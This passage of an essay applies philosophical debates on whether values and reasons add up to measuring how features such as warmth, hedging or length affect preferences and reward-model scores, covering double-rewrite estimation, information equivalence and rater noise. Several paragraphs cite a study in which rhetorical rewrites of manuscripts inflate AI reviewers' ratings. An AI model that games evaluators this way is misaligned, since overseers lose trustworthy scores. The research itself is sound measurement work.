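Brown considers values of statements about how things are, such as "she is virtuous and happy". He counts one statement as a part of another if the second cannot be true without the first, so "she is virtuous" is a part of "she is virtuous and happy". The obvious definition of additivity, which he calls naive, is that for any two statements $X$ and $Y$,

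$$v(X \text{ and } Y) = v(X) + v(Y).$$

The formula has the absurd consequence that everything has zero value. Let $Y$ be the same statement as $X$. Since "$X$ and $X$" means no more than $X$, the formula gives $v(X) = 2v(X)$, so $v(X) = 0$. Oddie had found the same absurdity in a closely related condition in 2001. Naive additivity does rule out the Kantian view, but only because it rules out every view on which anything is better than anything else.

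The trouble, according to Brown, is double counting. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" look like separate parts, but each of them entails "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that shared part twice. His corrected definition adds only parts that do not overlap:

$$v(X \text{ and } Y) = v(X) + v(\text{not-}X \text{ or } Y)$$

The second term covers what $Y$ adds once we already have $X$. If we keep dividing a description this way, we arrive at statements that each exclude just one of the possible situations. Brown gives a general formula for their values, and applying it to the Kantian table produces these:

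| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| She is not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| She is not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| She is not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| She is not both vicious and happy | 4 |

Describing someone as virtuous and happy asserts the last three statements, whose values add up to 6. A vicious and happy person makes the first three true, for a total of 0. The other two totals also match. Making a virtuous person happy replaces the first statement with the second, a gain of 2, while making a vicious person happy replaces the fourth with the third, a loss of 2. These replacements involve different statements, so they need not have the same value.

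Brown proves that, whatever values we give complete situations, we can always work backwards to values for their parts that add up to them. Properly defined, additivity therefore places no constraint on how we value complete situations. This coherent version of additivity does not support contrast arguments, and the version that would support them is absurd, so Brown suggests renaming their mistake the "Naive Additive Fallacy".

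One may object that working backwards is cheating, since additivity should mean that the values of the parts explain the value of the whole. Brown accepts that such an explanatory claim would be different and more substantial, but he finds it implausible. His smallest parts are the vaguest statements, and he thinks we should evaluate things from more information rather than less.

His result also holds only if the parts can be chosen after seeing the values. An analyst who asks whether value is the sum of one term for tone and one for correctness has fixed the parts in advance, and the cancellation conditions can rule this out.

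Oddie's solution lies between these positions. He counts values as additive if at least one way of dividing the situations into independent features makes them add up. The Kantian values don't add up when the features are virtue and happiness, but they do when happiness is replaced with desert, meaning that the person is happy if virtuous and unhappy if vicious. If virtue gets 4 points and desert gets 2, the totals are 6, 4, 2 and 0, as before. No redescription works if a happy virtuous person is better than the other three cases and those three are equally good. Brown considers Oddie's test arbitrary, partly because it cannot apply when there are exactly five possible situations, since five is prime and so cannot be the number of combinations of two or more features.

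### Parts that cannot exist on their own

Brown concludes that additivity matters only where the parts are "complete", meaning that they can exist independently. A bicycle pedal is complete, but redness is not, because nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red. He argues that the value of an incomplete thing has no practical importance of its own. For example, if someone asked whether you want it to be true that you either win the lottery or are killed, you would want to know which.

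When the parts are complete, additivity is a substantive claim that is often false. A painting may be good because its two halves contrast, even though neither half shows any contrast on its own.

Brown writes about intrinsic moral value and does not discuss AI responses, so applying his distinction to them extends his argument. Tone is an incomplete part because warmth cannot exist without a response that is warm, so a rater can never be shown warmth by itself. If Brown is right, better experiments would not tell us how much warmth is worth in itself, because the values that matter are those of whole responses. The worth of warmth can only be a summary of differences between those values, and the more the differences vary, the poorer the summary may be.

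Unlike a warm tone, a warm sentence can be a complete reply. "It's wonderful that you want to look after yourself" could be one, though it would be useless to somebody who asked about the benefits of exercise. The value of the full answer probably doesn't equal the value of the sentence alone plus the value of the plain answer alone, because a rater may like the sentence as an opening and resent it as the entire response. Calling both the sentence and the tone "warmth" makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that the tone also has a value of its own.

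### Do reasons add up?

A parallel dispute concerns reasons for action. On the additive model, each reason for or against an act has a weight, and whether one ought to do the act depends on the sum of these weights. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (2021) rejects the model but acknowledges its attractions: it is simple, it fits the experience of being pulled in different directions, and it would justify the use of contrast cases.

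Critics have produced cases that don't seem to fit. In one, from the philosopher John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they are a weaker reason because the rain makes the heat more bearable. In one of Keeling's cases, a bomb explodes if exactly one of two switches is flipped. If only one of two villains reaches his switch, we ought to panic, but if both do, we needn't, and no pair of weights can reproduce this pattern.

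Defenders answer that such cases rest on a mistake about what the reasons are. Our reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and the villains' movements matter only because they affect whether it does. In *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, Wedgwood develops a systematic defence along these lines. He holds that reasons rest on values, such as fairness or self-interest, and that we should combine the values rather than the facts we cite. From this and further premises, he derives that the combination must be additive, by analogy with a theorem about combining individual preferences into a social one. He treats heat and rain as evidence about a single value, how unpleasant the run will be, rather than as two separate reasons to add. Hot days are normally dry and rainy days normally cool, so either fact alone suggests an unpleasant run, while both together suggest a tolerable one.

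Even if this defence succeeds, it does little to help someone who relies on contrast cases. It preserves additivity for underlying values, which we have to identify by argument, but not for facts we can observe and vary, such as heat and rain. The properties of a text that an experimenter can change, such as a friendly opening, are much more like heat and rain. Raters may respond additively to kindness and usefulness while their response to the opening still depends on the rest of the text.

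In the main argument, Keeling uses cases that additivists should want to include, to try to avoid the reply that the reasons are misidentified. You ought to buy a certain plant only if it needs little water *and* flowers in summer. You ought to enter a shop if it sells baked beans *or* purple scarves, since both are on your list. If a factor counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the two factors have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the total is $w_1 - w_2$ when only the first is present and $w_2 - w_1$ when only the second is. Each total is the negative of the other, so they cannot both be above zero, as the shop case requires, or both below it, as the plant case requires.

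The plant case requires both totals to fall short, and the shop case requires both to be enough. Either is possible only if both totals are exactly zero, so the verdict depends on how the model treats a tie. If a tie is enough to act on, the model gets the shop right and the plant wrong, and if it isn't, the reverse.

Keeling considers several repairs, including imprecise weights and giving absent factors no weight, and finds that the problem recurs. The most natural repair is to add a constant that makes the act easier or harder to justify. He objects that the constant would have to differ between the two kinds of case, and that nothing in our deliberation seems to correspond to it.

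That objection is much weaker when someone chooses between two options, because the rival option's score serves as the constant. Suppose warmth and brevity each add 1 point to a response that otherwise scores 0. The response needs both features to be the likelier choice against a rival that scores 1.5, but only one of them against a rival that scores 0.5, even though the scores are additive in both cases. So if a feature changes the winner only when another feature is present, that does not prove the two interact, and analysts need to look at how strongly raters favour each response as well as which one wins. The bomb is a harder case, because no constant can make its pattern additive.

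### When the value itself changes

Moore thought that a part has the same value in every whole. On his view, the pain of a deserved punishment is as bad as any other pain, and the punishment improves only the value of the whole. Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of holism, the view that the value of a feature, or the reason it gives us, can change with the context. A holist can say that the pain is not bad when the guilty suffer it. In Dancy's numerical example, Moore gets a total of −4 from −5 for the crime, −5 for the punishment and +6 for their combination, while a holist could get the same total from −5 for the crime and +1 for the punishment. Since the totals are the same, no contrast between complete cases can decide between these accounts.

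They agree that a part's effect on the whole may vary, but their more important disagreement is about how much. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes particularists as believing that reasons depend so thoroughly on context that the search for exceptionless moral principles is misguided. *Moral Generalism* (Väyrynen 2006) replies that principles can accommodate holism if they are suitably hedged. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton) discusses a weaker particularism, on which some considerations switch between counting for and against as the context changes, while others always count the same way.

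Context may even include the other option in the comparison. The philosopher Larry Temkin calls an ideal essentially comparative if the factors relevant to judging two alternatives depend on which alternatives are being compared. His example is inequality in a puzzle from Derek Parfit. The puzzle starts with a population of very well-off people, then adds a separate group whose lives are worth living but much less good, without affecting anyone else. The resulting inequality may be a real objection if the alternative is a world in which the added people are better off, but it doesn't seem to be one if the alternative is that they never exist.

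Dancy argues that Temkin conflates the idea that an option's value depends on the alternative it is compared with and the idea that a situation's history affects its value. Only the first threatens transitivity, since A could then be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. In *Essentially Comparative Value Does Not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield (2016) argues that even this threat is very limited.

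Preference judgements could depend on the alternative in the same way. A rater might welcome the warm exercise answer next to a curt one, but find the same warmth cloying next to an answer that is more quietly friendly. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score regardless of what it is compared with, which rules out this kind of dependence. An analyst who uses the model therefore assumes that the value of warmth is not essentially comparative.

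### What one contrast can still establish

None of these objections applies to the first three steps of a contrast argument. If two cases differ in only one factor and one is worse, then the factor matters in that setting, and the claim that it never matters is false. Similarly, if Rachels was right that the Smith and Jones cases are equally bad, then killing is not *always* worse than an otherwise identical letting die. This result is significant because people who defend the distinction often state it without exceptions.

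The bathtub pair does not settle the question about doctors, which requires a pair of doctors. Rachels also had cases about doctors. He described a patient dying in agony of throat cancer who asks for an end to it, and pointed out that withholding treatment may prolong suffering that a lethal injection would stop. This is a strong argument that letting die is sometimes the worse choice, and it does not depend on the bathtub pair. But the two choices also differ in how much the patient suffers, so the case doesn't test killing against letting die with everything else the same. For that, we would have to imagine that the patient dies equally soon and suffers equally either way, and then judge the two doctors directly.

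Nor does a contrast reveal how *much* a factor matters elsewhere, since even preferential independence would carry over only its direction.

Someone who accepts the weaker particularism could agree with all this and still hope that the factor under study is one of the factors that always count the same way. That hope may be justified for some factors, but we cannot tell which ones from a single pair of cases.

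## Making two responses that differ in one feature

Hill objects that Rachels's two cousin cases differ in more than one factor, and the same objection applies to many pairs of AI responses. A person or program that rewrites a response to change its tone may also change its length, grammar or claims.

### From a feature to a pair

Before writing a warm version of the plain exercise answer, an analyst has to define warmth precisely enough that readers would usually agree which of two responses has more of it. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) treats a feature as a description in words plus a test that sorts texts into those that have it and those that don't. A short program could test for one of the paper's features, triple spaces between words, but a test for warmth would have to rely on the judgement of a reader or a language model.

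Next, the analyst writes the rewrite instruction, and its wording affects what she will measure. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, point out that "helpful" is vague in an instruction to make a response more helpful, and that adding "providing additional relevant information" makes it more precise. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to change only the chosen feature, then read the results and revised the instruction. For example, when a response was a question, GPT-4o often answered it, so they added a sentence forbidding that. They also found that some responses have no clear level of the feature. After its sentiment was rewritten twice, a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size became one about folding them to be "annoyingly the same size". An analyst should leave such responses out.

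More detailed instructions can keep the edits local. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model find the exact passages where a behaviour appears. The rewriting model then edits only those passages, unless the answer would be incoherent without further changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instructs the model to identify the elements of a response that raise or lower the chosen attribute, change them, and reassess whether the attribute has improved. This reassessment covers only the attribute, so someone still has to check that the rest of the response stayed the same.

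Hand editing gives the most control over the pair. An editor can add the warm sentence before the plain answer and leave every other word unchanged. Reber and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark in which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change features such as whether the ambience sounded pleasant. But hand editing is slow, and a study may need thousands of pairs.

A quicker way is to prompt a language model twice, adding a request such as "respond in a kind way" the second time. The two answers may also name different benefits of exercise or put them in a different order, so comparing them doesn't isolate warmth. The comparison does suit a developer who wants to know what adding that request would do to a product, because all the resulting changes matter to her.

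Rewriting an existing response with a language model keeps more of the text and is still cheap. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the rewrites. Wang and colleagues rewrite each response twice, once to have the feature and once to lack it, so both members of the pair are rewrites. They also use models from three companies. If a preference appears with all three, one model's habits are unlikely to explain it, though a habit all three share still could.

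The analyst can check that the target feature changed by applying her test for it to both versions, or by asking readers who don't know which is which. Checking that nothing else changed is harder. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a strict automated check for edits that replace one detail of a user's request with a wrong one. A language model accepts an edit only if it swaps a single value and leaves the surrounding text intact. Changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends" fails because it adds information. Adding a warm opening to a response would also fail, because it adds a sentence.

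*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed looser checks because it had language models rewrite whole research manuscripts in different rhetorical styles. A program compared each rewrite's citations, labels, code and bibliography with the original and sent violations back for repair. The models could still reword captions, tables and the discussion of results, and the program could miss a change in meaning there because automated checks of this kind catch only the changes they were designed to find.

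### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed RATE to deal with off-target changes that nobody has listed. They apply it to reward models. Let $w_i$ be 1 if response $y_i$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $R(y_i)$ be the reward model's score for $y_i$. $\mathrm{Re}(y_i, w)$ is the text that a language model produces when told to rewrite $y_i$ so that the feature is set to $w$ and everything else stays the same.

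The naive estimate compares responses as they come. With $n_1$ responses that have the feature and $n_0$ that lack it,

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(y_i)$$

Comparing existing responses that have a feature with those that lack it mixes the effect of the feature with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. If the warm responses in a dataset are also better formatted, the estimated value of warmth will include the benefit of formatting.

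The single-rewrite estimate compares each response with its own rewrite and averages the differences:

$$\tilde{\delta}_i = \begin{cases} R(y_i) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(y_i) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

For the double-rewrite estimate, the model also rewrites the rewrite back to the original level of the feature. The original then drops out of the comparison:

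$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews, using a feature that should be irrelevant to quality, whether a review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that begin with a vowel. One of these, which opens "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o dropped "It" to make the review begin with a consonant, but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o put "It" back, it left the typos corrected, and the score stayed at −5.6.

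The single-rewrite difference for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model strongly disliked opening vowels. The double-rewrite difference is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The paper pairs this review with one that begins with a consonant and has no added typos:

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening vowel, typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Opening consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

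If these two reviews were the whole dataset, the naive estimate of the effect of an opening vowel would be −2.4. The single-rewrite estimate would be −1.0, the average of −2.0 and 0, and the double-rewrite estimate would be −0.05. GPT-4o also made an error in rewriting the other review. It changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the review begin with a vowel, then wrote "My ex-girlfriend" when it reversed the change. Both rewrites contain "ex-girlfriend", so the error barely affects the comparison between them.

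### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. One is that the off-target changes don't depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature. GPT-4o meets this condition for typos if it corrects them just as often when adding an opening vowel as when removing one.

One of the paper's sentiment rewrites suggests how this can fail. In the original response, potatoes, okra and several other vegetables "are popular choices". GPT-4o changed this to "unpopular choices" to make the text negative, then to "offer unique and exciting options" to make it positive again. Each rewrite changed the claim about the vegetables as well as the sentiment, so rewriting twice doesn't remove the unwanted change. A reward model scored the original 0.109, the negative version 0.090 and the second rewrite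 0.107, and we can't tell how much of the difference comes from tone and how much from the altered claim.

The other assumption is that the reward model's score is a sum of two parts:

$$R = A(w, z) + E(e)$$

Here $e$ stands for features that rewriting may disturb, such as typos, and $z$ for those it leaves alone, such as the topic. Both parts may also depend on the prompt. Take a response that has the feature, and call its original off-target state $e_0$, the state after one rewrite $e_1$, and the state after two rewrites $e_2$. The estimates for this response are then

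$$\text{single: } A(1,z) - A(0,z) + [E(e_0) - E(e_1)]$$

$$\text{double: } A(1,z) - A(0,z) + [E(e_2) - E(e_1)]$$

The bracket in the single-rewrite line contains the effect of correcting the typos. In the double-rewrite line, both states result from rewriting. If the errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, the bracket averages zero over many responses, which leaves the effect of the feature.

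The formula has no term that combines $w$ with $e$. It allows the feature to interact with the prompt and with anything the rewriter leaves alone, but not with anything the rewriter disturbs. An interaction of the excluded kind can bias the very method that analysts use to isolate the feature. Suppose, for example, that a warm opening improves a tidy answer but makes a careless one seem insincere:

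| | Plain | Warm | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With typos | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Without typos | 2 | 3 | +1 |

If every response in the dataset is plain and full of typos, adding warmth alone would lower each score by 0.5. But the rewriter also removes the typos, so the warm rewrite scores 3, and making that rewrite plain again lowers the score to 2. The single-rewrite estimate of warmth's effect is 3, and the double-rewrite estimate is 1. The double-rewrite estimate is correct for responses without typos, but every response in the dataset has typos, so the estimate has the wrong sign for all of them.

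Something similar may happen when a rewrite changes the type of response. In another of the paper's examples, the original response asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o's positive rewrite explained the service of that name instead, and so did the negative rewrite it made from the positive one. The original scored 0.077, the positive rewrite 0.108 and the negative rewrite 0.094, so the single-rewrite difference is 0.031 and the double-rewrite difference is 0.014. The double-rewrite difference is the better estimate of how sentiment affects the score of an explanation, but we don't know whether sentiment has the same effect on a request for clarification.

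Reber and colleagues say that their assumptions are sufficient, not necessary, and that the proof shows only that imperfect rewrites can sometimes yield a causal effect. The practical case for the method therefore rests more on experiments than on the proof.

### Tests of the method and the effect of length

In the typo experiment, Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words in reviews that begin with a vowel. The true effect of the vowel should stay near zero. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

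In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, a program that judges whether a review is positive. Length should hardly affect its output. They selected reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell to zero. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly across these steps. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, and only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. A test with helpfulness and complexity gave similar results, but the researchers could check only that the estimate stayed stable, because they didn't know the true effect.

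These tests are good evidence that rewriting twice removes the influence of features that merely accompany the target, but weaker evidence about interactions between features. The researchers chose vowels and typos partly because they expected the two not to interact, so their experiment was designed to satisfy the additivity assumption. A harder test would use a target whose effect is known to depend on something the rewriter changes.

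On real reward models, the method gave much smaller effects than the naive comparison for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They compared a model called FsfairX with one designed to correct several of FsfairX's supposed biases, including length. The double-rewrite estimate showed a smaller improvement on length than had first appeared. Researchers have since used the method to compare reward models with people.

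Other designs subtract the effect of editing without a second rewrite. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) studies systems in which one model rewrites retrieved documents and another answers questions from them. To measure how much the presence of the correct answer in the rewritten text matters, the researchers mask that answer and record the loss in accuracy. They then subtract the loss caused by masking a different passage as a placebo. A comparable control for the warm exercise answer would be a plain answer with nine neutral words in front. This subtraction also assumes that editing disturbs both versions equally.

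Li and colleagues instead rewrite each original in two opposite directions. Rewrites that foregrounded a manuscript's contributions raised its overall rating from AI reviewers by 0.19 points on average, but rewrites that blended the contributions into the narrative also raised it, by 0.05 points. An analyst who saw only the first result would credit all 0.19 points to the foregrounding. The difference between the two versions is 0.14 points, which excludes the effect of any changes common to both rewrites.

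### Why adding and removing can give different answers

If two responses differ only in warmth, it doesn't matter whether the analyst added warmth to one or removed it from the other, because the pair contains the same two texts either way. Averages over many pairs can still depend on the direction of the edit, because responses that already have a feature usually differ in other ways from those that lack it.

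Statisticians call the average effect among responses that have the feature the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT. The average among those that lack it is the effect on the untreated, or ATU. RATE estimates both, then weights them by the number of responses in each group to get the overall average effect.

Suppose 60% of an assistant's responses are warm, and they mostly answer light questions, where removing the warmth would lower the score by 1 point. The other 40% are plain and mostly answer serious questions, where adding warmth would lower the score by 0.5 points. The effect of warmth on the warm responses (ATT) is +1, its effect on the plain ones (ATU) is −0.5, and the overall effect is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4. A developer deciding whether to make the warm responses plainer needs the ATT, while one who wants to make the plain responses warmer needs the ATU and would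 be misled by the positive overall effect. Reber and colleagues find that the ATT and ATU can differ substantially in real data.

He and colleagues edit responses in both directions to test explanations of a reward model's scores, and use the results as training data. Given two responses, their system names behaviours that might account for the higher score. A rewriting model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. In one set-up, adding the behaviour raised the score for 65% of the explanations, removing it lowered the score for 59%, and 48% passed both tests. About 17% therefore passed only the addition test, and 10% only the removal test. Some of these behaviours may matter in one response but not the other. In other cases, the rewriting model may have made a poor edit, or the explanation may have been wrong.

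When two edits of the same text change a feature in opposite directions, their effects can also differ in size. In Li and colleagues' experiment, more assertive claims of novelty raised AI reviewers' ratings by 0.19 points on average, and more cautious ones lowered them by 0.35. This could mean that AI reviewers respond more strongly to caution than to boldness, or that rewriting itself lowers ratings. If rewriting lowered every rating by 0.08 points, the gain from boldness and the loss from caution would be equal, at 0.27 points each. The difference of 0.54 points between the bold and cautious versions would be the same with or without an effect of rewriting, as long as that effect is equal in both directions.

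### Features that come as a bundle

Some features are easy to change separately even when they appear in the same phrase. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the example of "a gay man", which includes both a sexual orientation and a gender. You can change only the gender by writing "a gay woman", or only the orientation by writing "a straight man".

Length is harder to separate from content, because a longer answer usually says more. He and colleagues lengthen a short answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy", by repeating the figure in a second sentence. This keeps the information the same but adds repetition, which readers may dislike for its own sake. In another example, they make the answer seem better calibrated by adding "with roughly 80–90% confidence", which also adds a claim that nothing in the user's question supports.

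The same difficulty affects RATE's result on length. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else", which is impossible for most answers. One original was a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives. The longer version tidied the formatting and explained the points. When GPT-4o shortened that version, the result still explained the first point, which the original had only named. A reward model scored the original 0.134, the longer version 0.174 and the shortened version 0.163, so the single-rewrite difference is 0.040 and the double-rewrite difference is 0.010.

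Part of that reduction properly corrects for the tidier formatting, but part may arise because the shortened version kept some of the added information. If that happens often, the double-rewrite estimate will understate the difference between a terse answer and a full one. The finding that naive comparisons exaggerate the effect of length is well supported for the kind of lengthening GPT-4o does, but its implications for length in general are less clear.

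Wang and colleagues discourage their system from proposing features that would require major changes to a response. Their paired responses therefore differ less in other ways, but the method is of little use for studying features such as thoroughness, which involve several changes at once. For those, an analyst can test the changes together and describe the combination, for example as "longer and more informative". She can also build several pairs, one that adds only repetition and another that adds facts, and see whether raters treat them differently.

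Social scientists face the same problem when they study texts as treatments, varying them to measure an effect on readers. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) argues that nearly all such work depends on a simplified representation of the text, and that estimating the representation creates its own risks. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) cites two later papers, Fong and Grimmer's *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023) and one by Imai and Nakamura (2024) that applies generative AI to texts as treatments.

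*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) calls the feature under study the focal part of a text and everything else the non-focal part. Researchers have to approximate the non-focal part, and whatever they leave out can bias the estimate. The paper assesses this risk using fidelity, which is roughly how well the approximation captures the non-focal part, and overlap, which is roughly whether texts with and without the feature are otherwise comparable. There is a trade-off between the two. For example, if the feature is length and the approximation includes every fact in an answer, fidelity is high, but an answer with ten facts may have no counterpart half as long with the same facts.

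### Features that change what a reader infers

Two responses that differ by one word can still differ in several ways for the reader. Suppose one says that exercise "reduces stress" and the other that it "probably reduces stress". A rater who prefers the first may dislike hedging, but she may also have inferred from "probably" that the evidence is weak or that the writer knows less about the subject. Careful editing can't prevent these inferences.

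Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, analyse this problem for surveys that describe an imaginary situation and vary one detail. Two versions are information equivalent if the detail doesn't change what respondents believe about the background. If $Z$ is the version and $B_i$ is what respondent $i$ believes about the background, the condition is

$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every respondent } i$$

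Assigning versions at random doesn't guarantee this, because the version itself causes the change in belief. When the condition fails, a difference in answers may not reflect the detail the researchers meant to study.

In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy, others that it was not, and all said whether they would support attacking it. The researchers also asked placebo questions about things the label shouldn't affect, such as the country's region, religion and wealth ten years earlier. In the basic version, the groups' beliefs differed on all of these questions. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian country allied with the United States.

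The researchers compared three remedies. Telling respondents that the situation was not about any particular country had little effect. Specifying details such as alliances and trade reduced the differences on those details and closely related ones, but not on religion or region. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether a country stayed a democracy. An officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and the army took over only if the president died. Respondents then had less reason to connect the outcome with the country's wealth or religion. In a similar experiment, a lottery decided who got subsidised childcare at work, and some differences remained, perhaps because respondents inferred that a winner's firm offered more places.

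These remedies come from surveys about countries and employers, but they can be adapted to AI responses. Placebo questions are the easiest to adopt. After the choice, the analyst can ask raters how strong they think the evidence is and how much the writer seems to know. If their answers differ between the hedged and unhedged versions, raters are comparing more than the wording. Asking them to judge only the wording would probably help little, based on how the first remedy performed. Telling them that a doctor has confirmed both answers would hold one belief constant, but it would also make the word "probably" look odd.

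The analyst could instead tell raters that a program inserted or deleted the hedge at random. The hedge would then carry no information about the evidence, and any remaining preference would concern the wording. But the main purpose of a hedge is to inform readers about the evidence, so this may remove most of what people value in it.

The right comparison depends on what the analyst wants to know. A developer deciding how often an assistant should hedge needs to know how people respond to hedges in normal use, including what they infer from them. A researcher who wants to know whether people dislike tentative wording itself has to hold those inferences fixed, or at least measure them.

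## Collecting judgements and allowing for noise and presentation

After making a controlled pair, an analyst has to find out which response people prefer. Raters' choices don't always reflect their preferences, because they sometimes misread, get bored or click the wrong button. Collecting more judgements reduces the effect of these mistakes, but it doesn't help if the way the responses are displayed biases every rater in the same direction.

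### What one choice is worth

Suppose a rater picks the response she truly prefers 70% of the time. Before she chooses between the two exercise answers, the analyst thinks she is equally likely to prefer either, so the odds are 1 to 1. She then picks the warm one. Bayes' rule tells the analyst to multiply the odds by how much likelier this choice is if the rater prefers warm (0.7) than if she prefers plain (0.3):

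$$\text{odds} = 1 \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 2.33, \qquad P(\text{prefers warm}) = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3} = 0.70$$

Three independent choices of the warm answer multiply the odds by the same factor three times:

$$\text{odds} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7, \qquad P(\text{prefers warm}) = \frac{0.343}{0.343 + 0.027} \approx 0.93$$

A choice of the plain answer divides the odds by 2.33, so the probability depends only on the difference between the number of warm and plain choices. Two choices for warm and one for plain give a probability of 70%, the same as a single choice for warm.

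These figures assume that the rater has a preference. Suppose the analyst instead starts by giving equal probability to a preference for warm answers, a preference for plain answers and no preference. Three choices of the warm answer then raise the probability of a preference for warm answers to only 69%, because an indifferent rater would also choose the warm answer all three times in one case out of eight.

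A significance test instead assumes that the rater is indifferent. Its two-sided p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would give a result at least as lopsided, in either direction. For $n$ unanimous choices this is $2 \times (1/2)^n$, which is 0.25 for three choices, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six, so it takes six to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value of 0.25 after three choices is compatible with a probability of 93%, because the 93% relies on assumptions about the rater that the test doesn't make.

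Real judgements are rarely unanimous, so the analyst usually has to detect a modest majority. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a preference of a given size. To have 80% power to distinguish a true share $p$ from 50%, at the 0.05 threshold, she needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

judgements, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the threshold and the power. For a 60% preference the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39, the bottom is 0.1, and $n$ is about 194. A 70% preference needs only about 47 judgements, but a 55% preference needs about 783. Testing whether a preference differs between contexts usually takes more again.

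### Repeats, raters and pairs

The formula assumes independent judgements, and what the analyst can learn from them depends on who judges which pairs. If one rater judges the exercise pair many times, she learns about that rater and that pair. If many raters judge it once each, she learns what share of people prefer the warm version of that answer. To estimate the average effect of warmth, she needs many pairs, drawn from the mix of contexts she wants to describe.

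Suppose 60% of choices favour warmth on average, but the share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With $K$ pairs, $m$ raters per pair and a new rater for every judgement, the standard error of the estimated average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{K} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.15^2}{Km}}$$

The same 200 judgements then give very different precision:

| Pairs | Raters per pair | Standard error of the average |
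|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 4.7 points |
| 1 | 200 | 15.4 points |

Two hundred raters would measure the preference in a single pair quite precisely, but that pair might be unusual, and adding more raters would not reveal this. Similarly, if ten raters make all 200 judgements, the result depends heavily on their tastes. An analyst who wants an average should therefore spread her budget over many pairs and many raters, and reserve a small part for repeats, which show how much of the variation is noise.

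### How far raters agree with themselves and each other

If a rater judges the same pair twice, each time with probability $a$ of picking the response she prefers, and her errors are independent, she will make the same choice both times with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. A rater who picks her preferred response 70% of the time therefore repeats her choice only 58% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured self-agreement on AI responses. Participants saw a query and two responses side by side and chose on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. By the formula above, this corresponds to picking the preferred response about 80% of the time. This estimate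 is rough because it comes from only ten people, some may have remembered their first choice, and a switch to "about the same" counted as disagreement.

The unstable choices were mostly those where the rater had first called a response "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" choices. This is reasonable for building a clean test set, but it is harder to do with controlled pairs. When two responses differ in a single feature, one will often be only slightly better than the other. An analyst who kept only the "much better" choices would therefore discard most of her data, and the rest would come from the raters with the strongest feelings about the feature.

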